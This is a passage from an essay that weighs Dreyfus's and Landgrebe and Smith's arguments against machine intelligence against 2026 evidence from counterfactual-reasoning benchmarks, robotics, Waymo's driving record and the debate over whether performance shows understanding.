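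Models also have trouble with long counterfactuals. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 64.62 out of 100. Answers that read smoothly often left out a step between cause and effect or drifted away from the imagined situation. The score is hard to interpret because another OpenAI model graded the answers, and half of the score depends on whether an answer states its causal links clearly, which isn't the same as getting them right.

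Current models probably pass Pearl and Mackenzie's mini Turing test, which requires the ability of a three-year-old. Their failure to repair a greenhouse with two hidden faults does not change this, because a three-year-old could not do it either. The models are still unreliable at the causal work people expect from a scientist or an engineer.

### The body and Moravec's paradox

Dreyfus's doubts about machines without bodies became more specific over time. In 1992 he pointed out that reinforcement learning needs a rule for rewarding each action, which a game supplies but ordinary life does not. People manage without one because their needs, desires and emotions give them a sense of what is appropriate. By 2007 he thought that even a good computer model of the brain would also need a detailed model of a human body, including its pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He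 thought such a project had no chance of succeeding in the real world.

Developers got around the missing rule by using people's preferences as the reward, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The sense of what is appropriate still came from people with bodies, but the model learned it second-hand. The same is true of training on text, nearly all of which people wrote. Dreyfus could fairly say that language models depend on human embodiment in this way. But he was wrong to claim that the machine itself needed a body, since machines without one now converse, program and prove theorems.

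Machines without bodies might still be worst at perception and movement. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this gap, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On his account, perception seems easier to us than mathematics because we are much better at it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox mostly describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on, and does not predict which will turn out to be hard. Another possible reason for the gap is that text for training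 is plentiful, while detailed records of how people move and what they feel are scarce.

Robots have improved a good deal. Google DeepMind reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a robot that fails once in 25 attempts still needs someone nearby. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is far from reliable, and a simulated room is simpler than a real one, but the result suggests that a model can learn a fair amount about controlling a body without having one.

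Driverless cars provide much more evidence. Waymo's figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and show a much lower rate of injury crashes than for human drivers, although the analysis is the company's own. Driving on city streets requires quick judgments about people, signs and other cars, so Waymo's record is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is generally unable to cope with the physical world.

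In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after incidents of the kind Dreyfus expected. One car tried to get around the highway patrol, though almost any driver would have understood that everyone had to stop, even without having met that situation before. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). People also drive into closed roads, and they crash more often than Waymo's cars. A machine can therefore be safer than people on average and still make mistakes that few people would make.

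### Is AGI mathematically impossible?

Dreyfus did not think he had proved that an intelligent machine was impossible, but Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think they have. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose Landgrebe and Smith's book as the best book-length argument against imminent, world-ending AI.

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2nd ed., 2025) rests on two premises, according to the philosophers' directory PhilPeople. The first is that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. The second is that nobody can model such a system so that it runs on a computer. Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB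 philosopher*, 2022). AI's proofs of 2026 are impressive, but they are not a revolution of that kind.

The best reply is that the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because it also requires that a machine must model the brain to match what the brain does. Deep Blue matched Kasparov at chess without modelling his brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a machine would at least have to model human behaviour, which is just as complex and keeps changing. But that model need not be exact. Nobody can model the weather exactly, yet forecasts for the next few days are good enough to plan by. People can't predict one another exactly either, so a machine with human-level intelligence wouldn't have to.

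The second premise is open to doubt too. Freeman treated the brain as this kind of complex system, but he thought a digital computer could model its activity because that activity jumps between distinct states. He had programmed such a model, though only of how an animal recognises smells. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that people could in principle understand the brain's mechanisms and duplicate them in hardware, at least for restricted domains.

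### Doing and understanding

Dreyfus argued that tasks such as conversation and translation require understanding and that computers would therefore fail at them. If a computer succeeds at such a task, either it has the understanding or the task didn't require it, and in both cases part of his argument is wrong. Someone who accepts all these results can still say that the machine understands nothing, and that may be true. A model could answer questions about grief without anything like the experience of grief, and no test score would reveal the difference. But this reply can't save Dreyfus's original argument, because it implies that the tasks didn't require understanding.

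Fjelland has a similar difficulty. He took Mitsuku's failure to explain why a question was dumb as a sign that computers don't understand. But if failing to explain is evidence against understanding, explaining well must be some evidence for it, and current chatbots can easily explain why the question is dumb. He could define understanding so that no performance counts for or against it, but then Mitsuku's bad answers wouldn't support his conclusion either.

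Between these positions, researchers can still test for a kind of understanding that affects performance. A person who understands why a drug helps can usually say what would happen if doctors prescribed it differently, even if the drug's name changes. Models often lose some of this ability when names change. Their failures on renamed variables are therefore better evidence about what they understand than their successes on the original questions. Retraining them on the renamed versions would tell us little unless they also coped with a new change.
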